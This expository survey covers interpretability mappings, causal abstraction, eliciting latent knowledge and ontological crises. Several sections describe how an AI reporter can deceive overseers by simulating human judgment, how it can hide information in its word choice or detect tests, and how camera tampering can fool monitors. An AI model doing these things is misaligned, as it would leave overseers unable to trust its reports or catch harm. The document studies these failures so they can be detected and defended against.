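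Suppose a theory of the vault says that there are four things and that each "guards" exactly one other, in a ring. After the theft, the vault contains a pedestal, a camera, a door and a photograph of the diamond. Let "guards" stand for the pairs pedestal–camera, camera–door, door–photograph and photograph–pedestal. The theory is then true of the vault even though the diamond is gone. It would be false if there were only three things. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* gives only this condition, that the new relations have to respect the original number of objects.

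The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument about words. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes it. If an interpretation makes a set of sentences true, we can reshuffle the objects and change what each word stands for to match. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although the words now refer to different things.

Putnam's best-known example reinterprets the words of a sentence without changing its truth value in any possible situation. In the example, "cat*" refers to cherries when a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, to cats when a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks otherwise. "Mat*" refers to trees, mats and quarks in those three cases, respectively. "A cat* is on a mat*" is then true exactly when "a cat is on a mat" is true, so someone who checked only whether the sentence was true could never discover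 that "cat*" sometimes refers to cherries.

One reply is to add a rule about reference, for example that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Putnam answered that the rule is "just more theory", because its own words, including "causes", can be reinterpreted in the same way. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, explains that this answer confuses two kinds of constraint. A theory-internal constraint works because speakers accept a certain description, while a theory-external constraint works because something is the case, whether or not anyone has written it down, so writing it down doesn't make it internal. Philosophers disagree about what the external constraints are. Candidates include causal links and David Lewis's idea that some things are naturally fitter to be referred to than others.

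The same distinction applies to a safety criterion. Suppose a designer adds the clause "the variable for the diamond must be caused by the diamond". If φ determines which internal quantities count as "caused" and "diamond", the clause only adds theory. The designer can add an external constraint by moving the real diamond and observing the variable.

Sher's *The model-theoretic argument* limits Putnam's conclusion in two ways. First, reshuffling objects does not affect some terms, such as "identical", "non-empty" and terms for how many things there are. A criterion that used only such terms would be safe from relabeling, but it could not mention diamonds. Second, Sher argues that a theory of reference is never a set of uninterpreted sentences. Other theories and other contact with the world must already have fixed the meanings of some of its words, and people can later revise those meanings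 while holding others fixed.

Russell's reply was similar. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, he held that people perceive some relations directly, which gives claims about structure enough empirical content to avoid triviality. Votsis goes further in *Is Structure Not Enough?* and denies that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative. Russell's reply is more useful to a designer, who can apply it by fixing some of the terms by observation.

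### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

A probe only has to read a value from a neural network's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, have a stricter standard for mappings. Under causal abstraction, changing that value must also change the network's output in the way a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigate how much this standard rules out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

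Their main example is a task with four short lists of numbers, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>4</sub>. The network must output whether x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> has the same truth value as x<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>4</sub>. One algorithm for the task uses one inner variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, then compares the two.

An alignment map connects the network to the algorithm. It is a reversible function that rewrites the activations in a layer as an equally long list of new numbers and sets aside a separate block of them for each inner variable. It does the same job as φ in the vault criterion. Researchers test it with interchange interventions, which have four steps:

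1. Run the network on a base input and rewrite its activations with the map.
2. Run it on a second input and copy the block for one variable from that run into the base run.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish from the altered activations.
4. Compare its output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the right answer is "true", but the items in the left pair differ in the second input. When the left variable takes its value from the second input, the algorithm compares "different" with "match" and returns "false", so the network should return "false" too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test cases in which the two outputs agree. Researchers usually find a good map by training one to raise this accuracy while leaving the network unchanged, just as the test of the vault criterion varies only the mapping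 and keeps the agent fixed.

### Theorem 1

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
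- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron in each layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps that insert values the network could reach from real inputs, which is also what researchers test in practice.

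The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs, which lets a single real number identify the whole input. The map, in effect an enormous lookup table, rewrites each ordinary activation so that every one of the new numbers identifies the input on its own. Each block then contains all the information the algorithm could use. A swap combines numbers from different runs and generally produces a list that no ordinary run produces. The map can translate that list back into any unused activation, so it is defined to use one from which the network gives the output the algorithm specifies. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many others around it.

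Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, since some language models may be unable to produce certain words. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data.

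### What the maps achieved in practice

The experiments compare three kinds of map. The identity map picks out individual neurons. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the space of activations but not bend it. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which the researchers can make larger or smaller.

The matching task used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher could reasonably have concluded from this that the network works out the two matches early and then combines them. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the evidence for that conclusion disappeared. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

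A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A short text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then breaks off as Kristi gives something to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose between them. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

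Before training, when the weights were still random, the non-linear map reached 100% for every model size. The two small models scored lower after training. On the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every training step, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. These results go beyond Theorem 1, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network that fails on ordinary runs can still score 100% because the score counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can rewrite the activations.

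The researchers could not always find a map that worked. When they repeated the language-model experiment with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, they failed for one, which they attribute to poor training of the map. On the matching task, an algorithm that just copies x<sub>1</sub> stayed at around 50%, or chance, with every kind of map. But when they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it scored over 99% on those same examples. This suggests that a suitable map existed but was too complicated for their mapping network to represent in full.

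In the most worrying experiment for an auditor, the researchers knew which computation each network was performing. They used two formulas that always give the same result, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", and trained one network to compute the first formula's inner variables and another to compute the second's. With linear maps, each network's second layer scored perfectly on the formula it was using, while the wrong formula scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished, and the second network scored perfectly on both formulas. Someone who relied on the non-linear maps could not have told which computation the network was performing.

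### Why accuracy on unseen data is not enough

The 100% scores on random language models came from sentences that the maps had not seen in training, so memorization does not explain them. A random network still carries its input forward in scrambled form, and a flexible map can unscramble it, recover the order of the names, and set new activations accordingly. Because a rule learned by the map can work on new sentences as well as one learned by the network, success on unseen data shows only that there is a rule somewhere in the combined system, and that rule may be entirely in the map.

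The test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random network but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. This is encouraging, but a map trained on many more names might learn to recognize the order of any two names and so succeed on the random network too.

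One way to test φ for the vault would be to leave out a whole method of theft during fitting and then check φ on that method. Setting aside random frames from the same recordings would be a weak test by comparison.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

Sutter and colleagues say that the triviality does not arise if the maps are, for example, linear. Their results partly support this. A linear map on the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's own progress at the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But in some cases a linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so linear maps may also partly learn the task.

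Restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks store concepts linearly. If an agent stores the diamond's location non-linearly, a linear φ may miss it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a form no linear map can separate, using direction for each symbol and magnitude for its position. At the time of writing, they knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable. This gives the assumption some support, but most of the searches had used linear tools.

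Linear maps can also be wrong. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model in which the subject's number, singular or plural, controls the verb, and an idle neuron has no effect. A linear map can treat the direction halfway between the number signal and the idle neuron as a single feature. Suppose the number signal is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the idle neuron is −3 for one gender and +3 for the other. A base sentence at (−1, −3) and a second sentence at (−1, +3) are then both singular. Replacing the base sentence's value along this diagonal with the second sentence's moves the base sentence to (2, 0), and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it.

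Relabeling is also linear. Exchanging the two numbers in the belief state (0.9, 0.1) is a reflection, and each of the 120 mappings in the five-state example is a linear map on the list of five probabilities. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the size of its linear maps so that they can never lengthen a vector. This prevents a map from amplifying a faint signal, but still allows it to exchange two numbers, since that does not lengthen the vector. Restricting φ to linear functions makes it much harder for φ to do the agent's computation, but does not determine which of the agent's variables is labeled "safe".

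### Trading accuracy against complexity

A designer could penalize complex maps instead of banning them, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. If a linear map scores 75% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, the designer has to decide whether the extra 25 points justify the added layers. Sutter and colleagues argue that without assuming linearity, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

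Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. Some accounted for how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels. Others plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, preferred the probe that gave the shortest description of the data, or trained probes without labels. None of these approaches settled the question, and it is likely to return with any powerful translator of activations, including natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text.

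A map's complexity is more informative when compared across stages of training. In the Pythia experiments, the largest model needed a complex map early in training, but one- and two-layer maps eventually became perfect. A drop in the required complexity suggests that the network has started to compute what the map used to compute. A designer could therefore report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy at several stages of training, without having to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The result depends on the kinds of map the designer tries, and it could mislead if training rewarded the agent for making the wrong variable easy to read.

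### Running the same procedure on a random network

Another check is to repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the map, on networks with random weights. If the maps fitted to those networks score as well, the original score is not evidence about what the trained network has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. Let T<sub>obs</sub> be the score on the real network and T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>B</sub> the scores on B randomized ones. Then

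p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T<sub>b</sub> ≥ T<sub>obs</sub>) / (B + 1).

If none of 99 randomized networks matches the real network's score, p = 1/100. With only 19, p cannot fall below 1/20, so a convincing result requires many repetitions. If every randomized network reaches 100%, as the Pythia models did when training and test sentences shared names, p = 1 and the real network's perfect score provides no evidence. When the training and test sentences used separate names, the random network failed, so a perfect score from the real network was informative.

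Other methods also fail this check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people or models can then describe in words. Researchers commonly grade a description by how well it predicts where the feature will appear in new text. The grades for trained and randomized transformers were similar, and both were far above those for a control that received random inputs. A feature can get a good grade because it reflects patterns in the text, even if it shows nothing about what the model computes from them.

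A criterion based on φ should have to pass the random-network control, because the effort of running it is small compared with the harm of relying on a meaningless map. However, the control cannot distinguish a correct mapping from one that tracks the wrong learned variable, such as the diamond's image on camera instead of the diamond. A random network has learned neither, so a φ that reads the image would pass easily.

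### Whether abstraction still explains anything

Geiger and his co-authors accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. They see the theorem as a stronger version of arguments by Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. They agree that, if the map is unrestricted, every network meeting the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, but they consider this a weak claim. A researcher can still use the map to work out how to intervene on the network to produce each effect the algorithm predicts, which is enough for someone who wants only that kind of control.

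Geiger and his co-authors illustrate what seems to be missing with a small circuit for the matching task. One of its inner variables, D<sub>1</sub>, records whether the left pair match, and the other, D<sub>2</sub>, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part of the circuit records whether the right pair match, but a map can recover that fact by checking whether D<sub>1</sub> equals D<sub>2</sub>. Under this map, the circuit implements the two-variable algorithm. The intervention is awkward because a researcher has to replace the rules that govern both D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> to set the variable for the left pair. Many people would deny that the circuit really works this way, and Geiger and his co-authors trace this reaction to expectations about good explanation.

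Geiger and his co-authors argue that a good explanation predicts what a system will do in unobserved cases, including after further training. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also manage shapes and arrows once they can tell up from down. An explanation will support such predictions only if its variables are close to the ones the system uses. They cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict behavior on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

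They are also somewhat reassured that the artificial maps are hard to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This holds for the algorithm that copies x<sub>1</sub>, but not for the random Pythia models, where the researchers found perfect maps with a million training interventions. The difficulty of finding these maps gives little protection against a developer with a large budget, or against training that rewards a passing verdict.

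Their account of representation is more useful to someone writing a criterion. An internal state represents a fact only if it carries information about the fact, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. A mapping that developers refit after every error does not meet the last condition. If φ outputs "safe" during a theft and the developers then redefine "safe" to make that output correct, the system can never fail the criterion.

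A developer who wants to rely on φ should fix it first, use it to predict what the agent will do in new kinds of situations, and treat every wrong prediction as evidence against it. For the vault, some of those situations must separate the diamond from its image, for example by covering the camera while the diamond stays in place.

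## Training a reporter to say what a model knows

Developers who need a mapping usually train one on examples instead of choosing it by hand. Christiano and colleagues do this for the SmartVault by attaching a reporter to its predictor. The predictor infers what is happening in the vault and then generates a video. The reporter uses the same inferences to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in words. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a reporter that tells people what the predictor knows, even about facts they cannot check.

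People supply the training answers, so developers have to use situations that people understand. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault. It could sometimes tamper with the camera, but only so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. They hope a reporter that learns to answer correctly here will still do so when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its plans.

People can be unable to work out a fact even when they have the same data as the AI. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams laser measurements of its surroundings to a human operator. The operator sees all the data but cannot make sense of it, while the drone can use it to judge the size and distance of objects.

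### Two reporters with the same score

A reporter could learn either of two functions. The direct translator translates the predictor's latent variables into human concepts, so its answers reflect the predictor's model of the world. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, which are all a person could see.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
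|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and holds a crude photograph in front of the lens | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and fakes the image perfectly | Gone | Safe | Safe, if anyone asked |

If the predictor has modeled each event correctly, the two reporters give different answers only on the perfect fake. Developers leave such cases out of the training set because people cannot label them reliably. Both reporters have zero loss on the cases people can check, so training on those labels does not favor either one.

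Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 clips and misjudge 100 of them because of the same misleading lighting effect. The direct translator disagrees with 100 labels, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000.

Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both points using causal influence diagrams. They count an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if the agent considers no other answer more likely:

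P<sub>A</sub>(Y = y | observations) ≥ P<sub>A</sub>(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′.

Here P<sub>A</sub> is probability according to the agent's own model, so an honest answer can be false. The proofs concern agents that do as well as possible on the training objective no matter how the environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, all of these agents are simulators. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless the method favors an honest agent for some reason other than performance.

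The theorem for perfect labels shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. It otherwise makes the problem easier for developers by assuming that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so even a perfect match between ontologies would not solve the problem. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

Training might still find the direct translator if that were the easier function to learn. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to find the relevant concepts in the predictor. But the simulator's size depends only on human reasoning, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as fields and particles, the translator has to identify atoms, molecules and solid objects in those terms before it can locate a diamond. As a hypothetical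 example, if a model of human reasoning needed a billion parameters and translation needed one parameter for every thousand in the predictor, the simulator would be smaller once the predictor had more than a trillion parameters.

### Better-informed labelers

Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker wins with a single plausible case, however unusual, as long as the reporter's answer is clearly wrong and the predictor clearly knows the right answer. They set this high standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has developed new ones. Training the reporter may also add only a little to the resources needed to train the predictor.

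The builder might start by having a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer is penalized for giving the wrong answer. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100. That reporter matches the operator's labels unless the predictor itself missed the tampering, in which case the direct translator would be wrong too. But the reporter that simulates the careful observer would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

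Next, the builder has AI assistants teach people whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker objects that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, may need far fewer resources to acquire knowledge than anyone would need to explain it. For example, training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take much more compute than training one that only predicts the shape. Within the budget, people would then remain ignorant of some of what the predictor has learned.

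The builder could instead use imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to people's own model of the world that most improves their predictions. The breaker points out that the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that model could predict the video very well and still not know how to label it.

All three proposals force the simulator to imitate a better-informed person. This helps in practice because it shrinks the set of attacks the reporter would miss, but it cannot rule out an attack that even this person would fail to notice.

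### Penalties on how the reporter works

When two reporters give the same answers, the builder can try to distinguish them by how they compute those answers. A penalty on complexity would favor the translator if the predictor were small, but the simulator if the predictor were large enough.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to work out its conclusions from the video, while the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage matters only if the training questions require difficult reasoning that the predictor has managed to do. Many questions may be easy for the simulator, and neither reporter could answer some of the hard ones, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that cleverly chosen training cases would make this penalty work.

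The builder can also penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip. The penalty can fail if a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has predicted the rigging, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can then finish before the translator does.

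Another penalty relies on the translator working with only one particular predictor. To find the diamond, the translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor built differently. A simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, and the builder can penalize reporters that do. The breaker responds with a reporter that first checks whether it is attached to the predictor it expects. If so, it simulates a person, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. This reporter has to store a description of the expected predictor, but the description can be short, just as a few laws of physics can govern an enormous number of atoms.

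Finally, the builder can compare answers across situations. If two break-ins are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, something is wrong. A bad reporter would have to keep its stories consistent across many cases, which might take more work than telling the truth. The breaker replies that a consistent false story probably always exists, and that it may be easy to find because it depends mostly on what people would accept. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive.

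### Proposals from the 2022 competition

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter for varying its answers, because a simulator always gives the same answer when the video is the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a person would consider compatible with the video, then answers as if that world were real. Suppose 1,000 videos look normal, people would put the chance of a hidden theft in each at 10%, and 100 of them do hide a theft. The reporter would announce about 100 thefts, but only about 10 of them would be real.

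A more popular proposal rewarded answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would not help much, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Restricting it to a few fixed answers and checking them for consistency would prevent this, but the reporter could then hide information in its answers about things the video doesn't show, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can drop such irrelevant questions, but they still need to ask whether someone tampered with the camera, and the video doesn't show that either.

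Other entrants tried to recognize a simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behavior. This fails if the simulator is scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to any other task. A scrambled simulator may still be simpler than a translator.

One prize went to a proposal based on continuity. A robber might put up a fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator gives nearly the same answer for the last two attempts, while the simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe". The builder could penalize such jumps between cases where the predictor's activations are similar. But similar activations can stand for very different situations. If the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its activations but would greatly change the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump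 too.

Another prize-winning idea used the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. The developer finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "gone", lets the predictor recompute everything that follows, and asks people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could use one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. When the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the change as a code for "suppose the diamond were gone" and simulates a person answering on that assumption. Changing the signal is easier than changing the predictor's real beliefs about the diamond, so the search for the smallest change finds the signal, and the reporter's answers still make sense to the people checking them.

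Three groups of entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, keeping each reporter close to the one before. The first might be honest because its predictor is simple, and small updates might keep the later ones honest. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. This approach runs into difficulty when a predictor starts to use a second, unrelated way of modeling the world. The reporter then needs a large addition all at once to translate the new model, and simulating a person for that part may be easier. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

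Some proposals were to train the reporter on judgments from increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains language models under oversight of varying quality and aims to draw on their knowledge of an ideal evaluator once they are in use. The objection from 2022 applies here too. A model may learn to imitate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the training data but can still be deceived. Labeling each judgment with the evaluator's quality discourages this, but no real judgment comes from a perfect evaluator, so the training data do not determine what the model will do when asked for a perfect evaluator's judgment.

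### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A researcher writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the language model's activations for both versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true. If p<sup>+</sup> is the probability for the "yes" version and p<sup>−</sup> the probability for the "no" version, the loss for the question is

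(p<sup>+</sup> − (1 − p<sup>−</sup>))² + min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The researchers also center the activations of the "yes" and "no" versions separately, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting which word ends the text.

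The probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions. They remained accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer incorrectly. This was good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model does not give.

However, the loss is very weak evidence of what the probe has found. A probe with a perfect score would still have one if all its answers were reversed, so even a successful search doesn't show which answer means "true". A probe for what people believe could also score perfectly, since most people who accept a statement reject its negation.

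Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the problem arises for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If h(q) is 1 when question q has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can set p<sup>+</sup> = h(q) and p<sup>−</sup> = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The method's final answer is the average of p<sup>+</sup> and 1 − p<sup>−</sup>, which is h(q), so a probe with a perfect score may report only whether the number of letters is even.

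The proof allows probes of any form, but a linear probe can find only features that a straight cut through the activations can separate, and truth might have been the most prominent of these. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by randomly adding "Banana" or "Shed" to questions, and many of the probes learned to tell which word was present instead of which answer was right. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could end up tracking her opinion, which is close to what a human simulator does.

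A designer can still use a consistency check to reject a mapping, since a probe that assigns high probability to both "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone" is faulty. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the mapping is correct.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Most of the proposals of 2021 and 2022 are no longer pursued, even by the Alignment Research Center, which collected them. According to its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the center had dropped most of the approaches in its original report and turned to heuristic explanations. These are accounts of why a network behaves as it does that support quantitative estimates but fall short of proof. The center planned to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection, among other things. If developers could explain why the predictor normally forecasts an image of a diamond, they could flag any case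 where it forecasts the same image for a different reason. This would catch a faked image without translating the predictor's beliefs into words.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the center adopted the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Random inputs are a poor way to find behavior that is rare but disastrous. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports success for wide, simple networks with random weights. Hilton compares this to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

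In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account posted in June 2026, Michael Winer describes mechanistic anomaly detection as mostly on hold at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He hopes it could one day distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone has hacked the cameras, but he writes that nobody has yet made the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. His account was still the newest post on ARC's blog in mid-November.

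The 2021 report gave Christiano's estimates as perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announces a return as the center's executive director and gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These estimates are for different goals, so they do not measure a loss of confidence. The current plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely and the second less likely than not.

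Most other researchers have moved from worst-case arguments to experiments. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* studies three families of models trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. In the techniques that worked best, researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and the model revealed the secret when it finished the reply. These techniques did not read activations. *MechELK* (2026) does, and it also checks whether a candidate feature has a causal effect on what the model says. It reports 34% fewer false positives than probing alone. This check removes features that the model doesn't use, but a human simulator's features would pass if the model used them to decide what to say.

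Models that answer questions about another model's activations, such as activation oracles, are also reporters, so they too can turn out to be translators or simulators. Demand for such tools is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic also counts eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems where a public benchmark can measure success.

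### Signs that a reporter has learned the wrong function

The most telling sign that a reporter is simulating a human viewer is that it mentions tampering only when a person could have seen it. A developer can test for this by staging pairs of thefts that differ in one visible clue, such as whether the fake screen rips. The diamond is gone in both, so a reporter that answers "gone" only when the screen rips is probably simulating a viewer. This result counts only if the predictor modeled both thefts correctly, so the developer should check that it can forecast something that depends on the diamond's absence, such as the reading of a scale under the pedestal that the reporter's human labelers never saw.

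The reporter's mistakes also help show what it has learned. Suppose people watch 200 staged incidents and misjudge 40 of them. If the reporter gets 38 of those 40 wrong and all the others right, it has almost certainly learned to copy human judgment. An honest reporter's mistakes would occur mostly where the predictor's forecasts are poor.

A developer with access to the activations can replace only the part that encodes the predicted video. If the reporter's answer changes from "gone" to "safe" along with the video, that is a bad sign. The developer can also keep the video and scramble everything else the predictor has inferred. A translator should then produce nonsense, so plausible answers suggest that the reporter never used the scrambled part. A bad reporter could also detect the scrambling and produce nonsense, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

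Some reporters compute the answer themselves instead of extracting it from the predictor. A developer can detect this by training a second reporter on a randomized predictor and comparing the two reporters' scores, which is the random-network control from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

The developer should count how often the reporter's answers match the staged facts, not how much they vary between cases with identical videos, because random answers would vary too. The reporter should also have to pass separately on each kind of question and each kind of theft, because it may translate some of the predictor's knowledge and answer the rest by simulating a person.

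If every failed test is added to the training data, the reporter may learn to imitate a person who knows about those particular tricks instead of reporting what the model knows, just as it could learn to imitate an observer who checks all 100 software flaws. Developers therefore need to replace any held-out method of theft once they have used it to correct the reporter.

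## Carrying a concept from one world model to another

A direct translator can exist only if the predictor's world model contains something that matches what the owner means by "diamond". An agent that keeps learning may start with an ontology its designers understand and later replace it with a better one. A human and an agent may also never have shared an ontology. Either way, a criterion written in the designers' terms cannot be evaluated in the agent's model until someone translates it.

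*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer mean anything. One example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as separate objects, so an agent that adopts one cannot plan for the goal until it reinterprets the goal. Similarly, an agent cannot evaluate "the diamond is in the vault with a probability of at least 0.8" in a model without a variable for the diamond.

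Defining the goal over observations would avoid the crisis, since the possible observations do not change with the ontology. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may try to manipulate its observations.

### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each observation. The old model, O<sub>0</sub>, has a table of transition probabilities T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> for each action x and a table of observation probabilities A<sub>0</sub>. The new model, O<sub>1</sub>, has its own tables, T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> and A<sub>1</sub>.

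The designers have written a utility function U that gives each old state a number. The procedure looks for a mapping φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). The mapping may spread one new state over several old ones, in which case the new utility is an average:

U<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>r</sub> φ(r | s) · U(r).

Here φ(r | s) is the share of new state s that the mapping assigns to old state r.

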